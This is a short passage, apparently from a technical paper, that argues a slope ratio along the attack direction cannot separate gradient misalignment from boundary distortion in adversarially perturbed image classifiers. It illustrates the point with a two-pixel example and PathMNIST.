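They are not evidence for gradient misalignment over boundary distortion, however, because the ratio measures only the slope in the attack direction. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the damaging perturbation moves one pixel up and the other down, the ratio stays at 1 and the step would not shrink, although gradient alignment would detect the curvature. If the ratio gives enough warning on PathMNIST, the dangerous curvature there probably lies at least partly along the attack direction, which is where it would be under boundary distortion.
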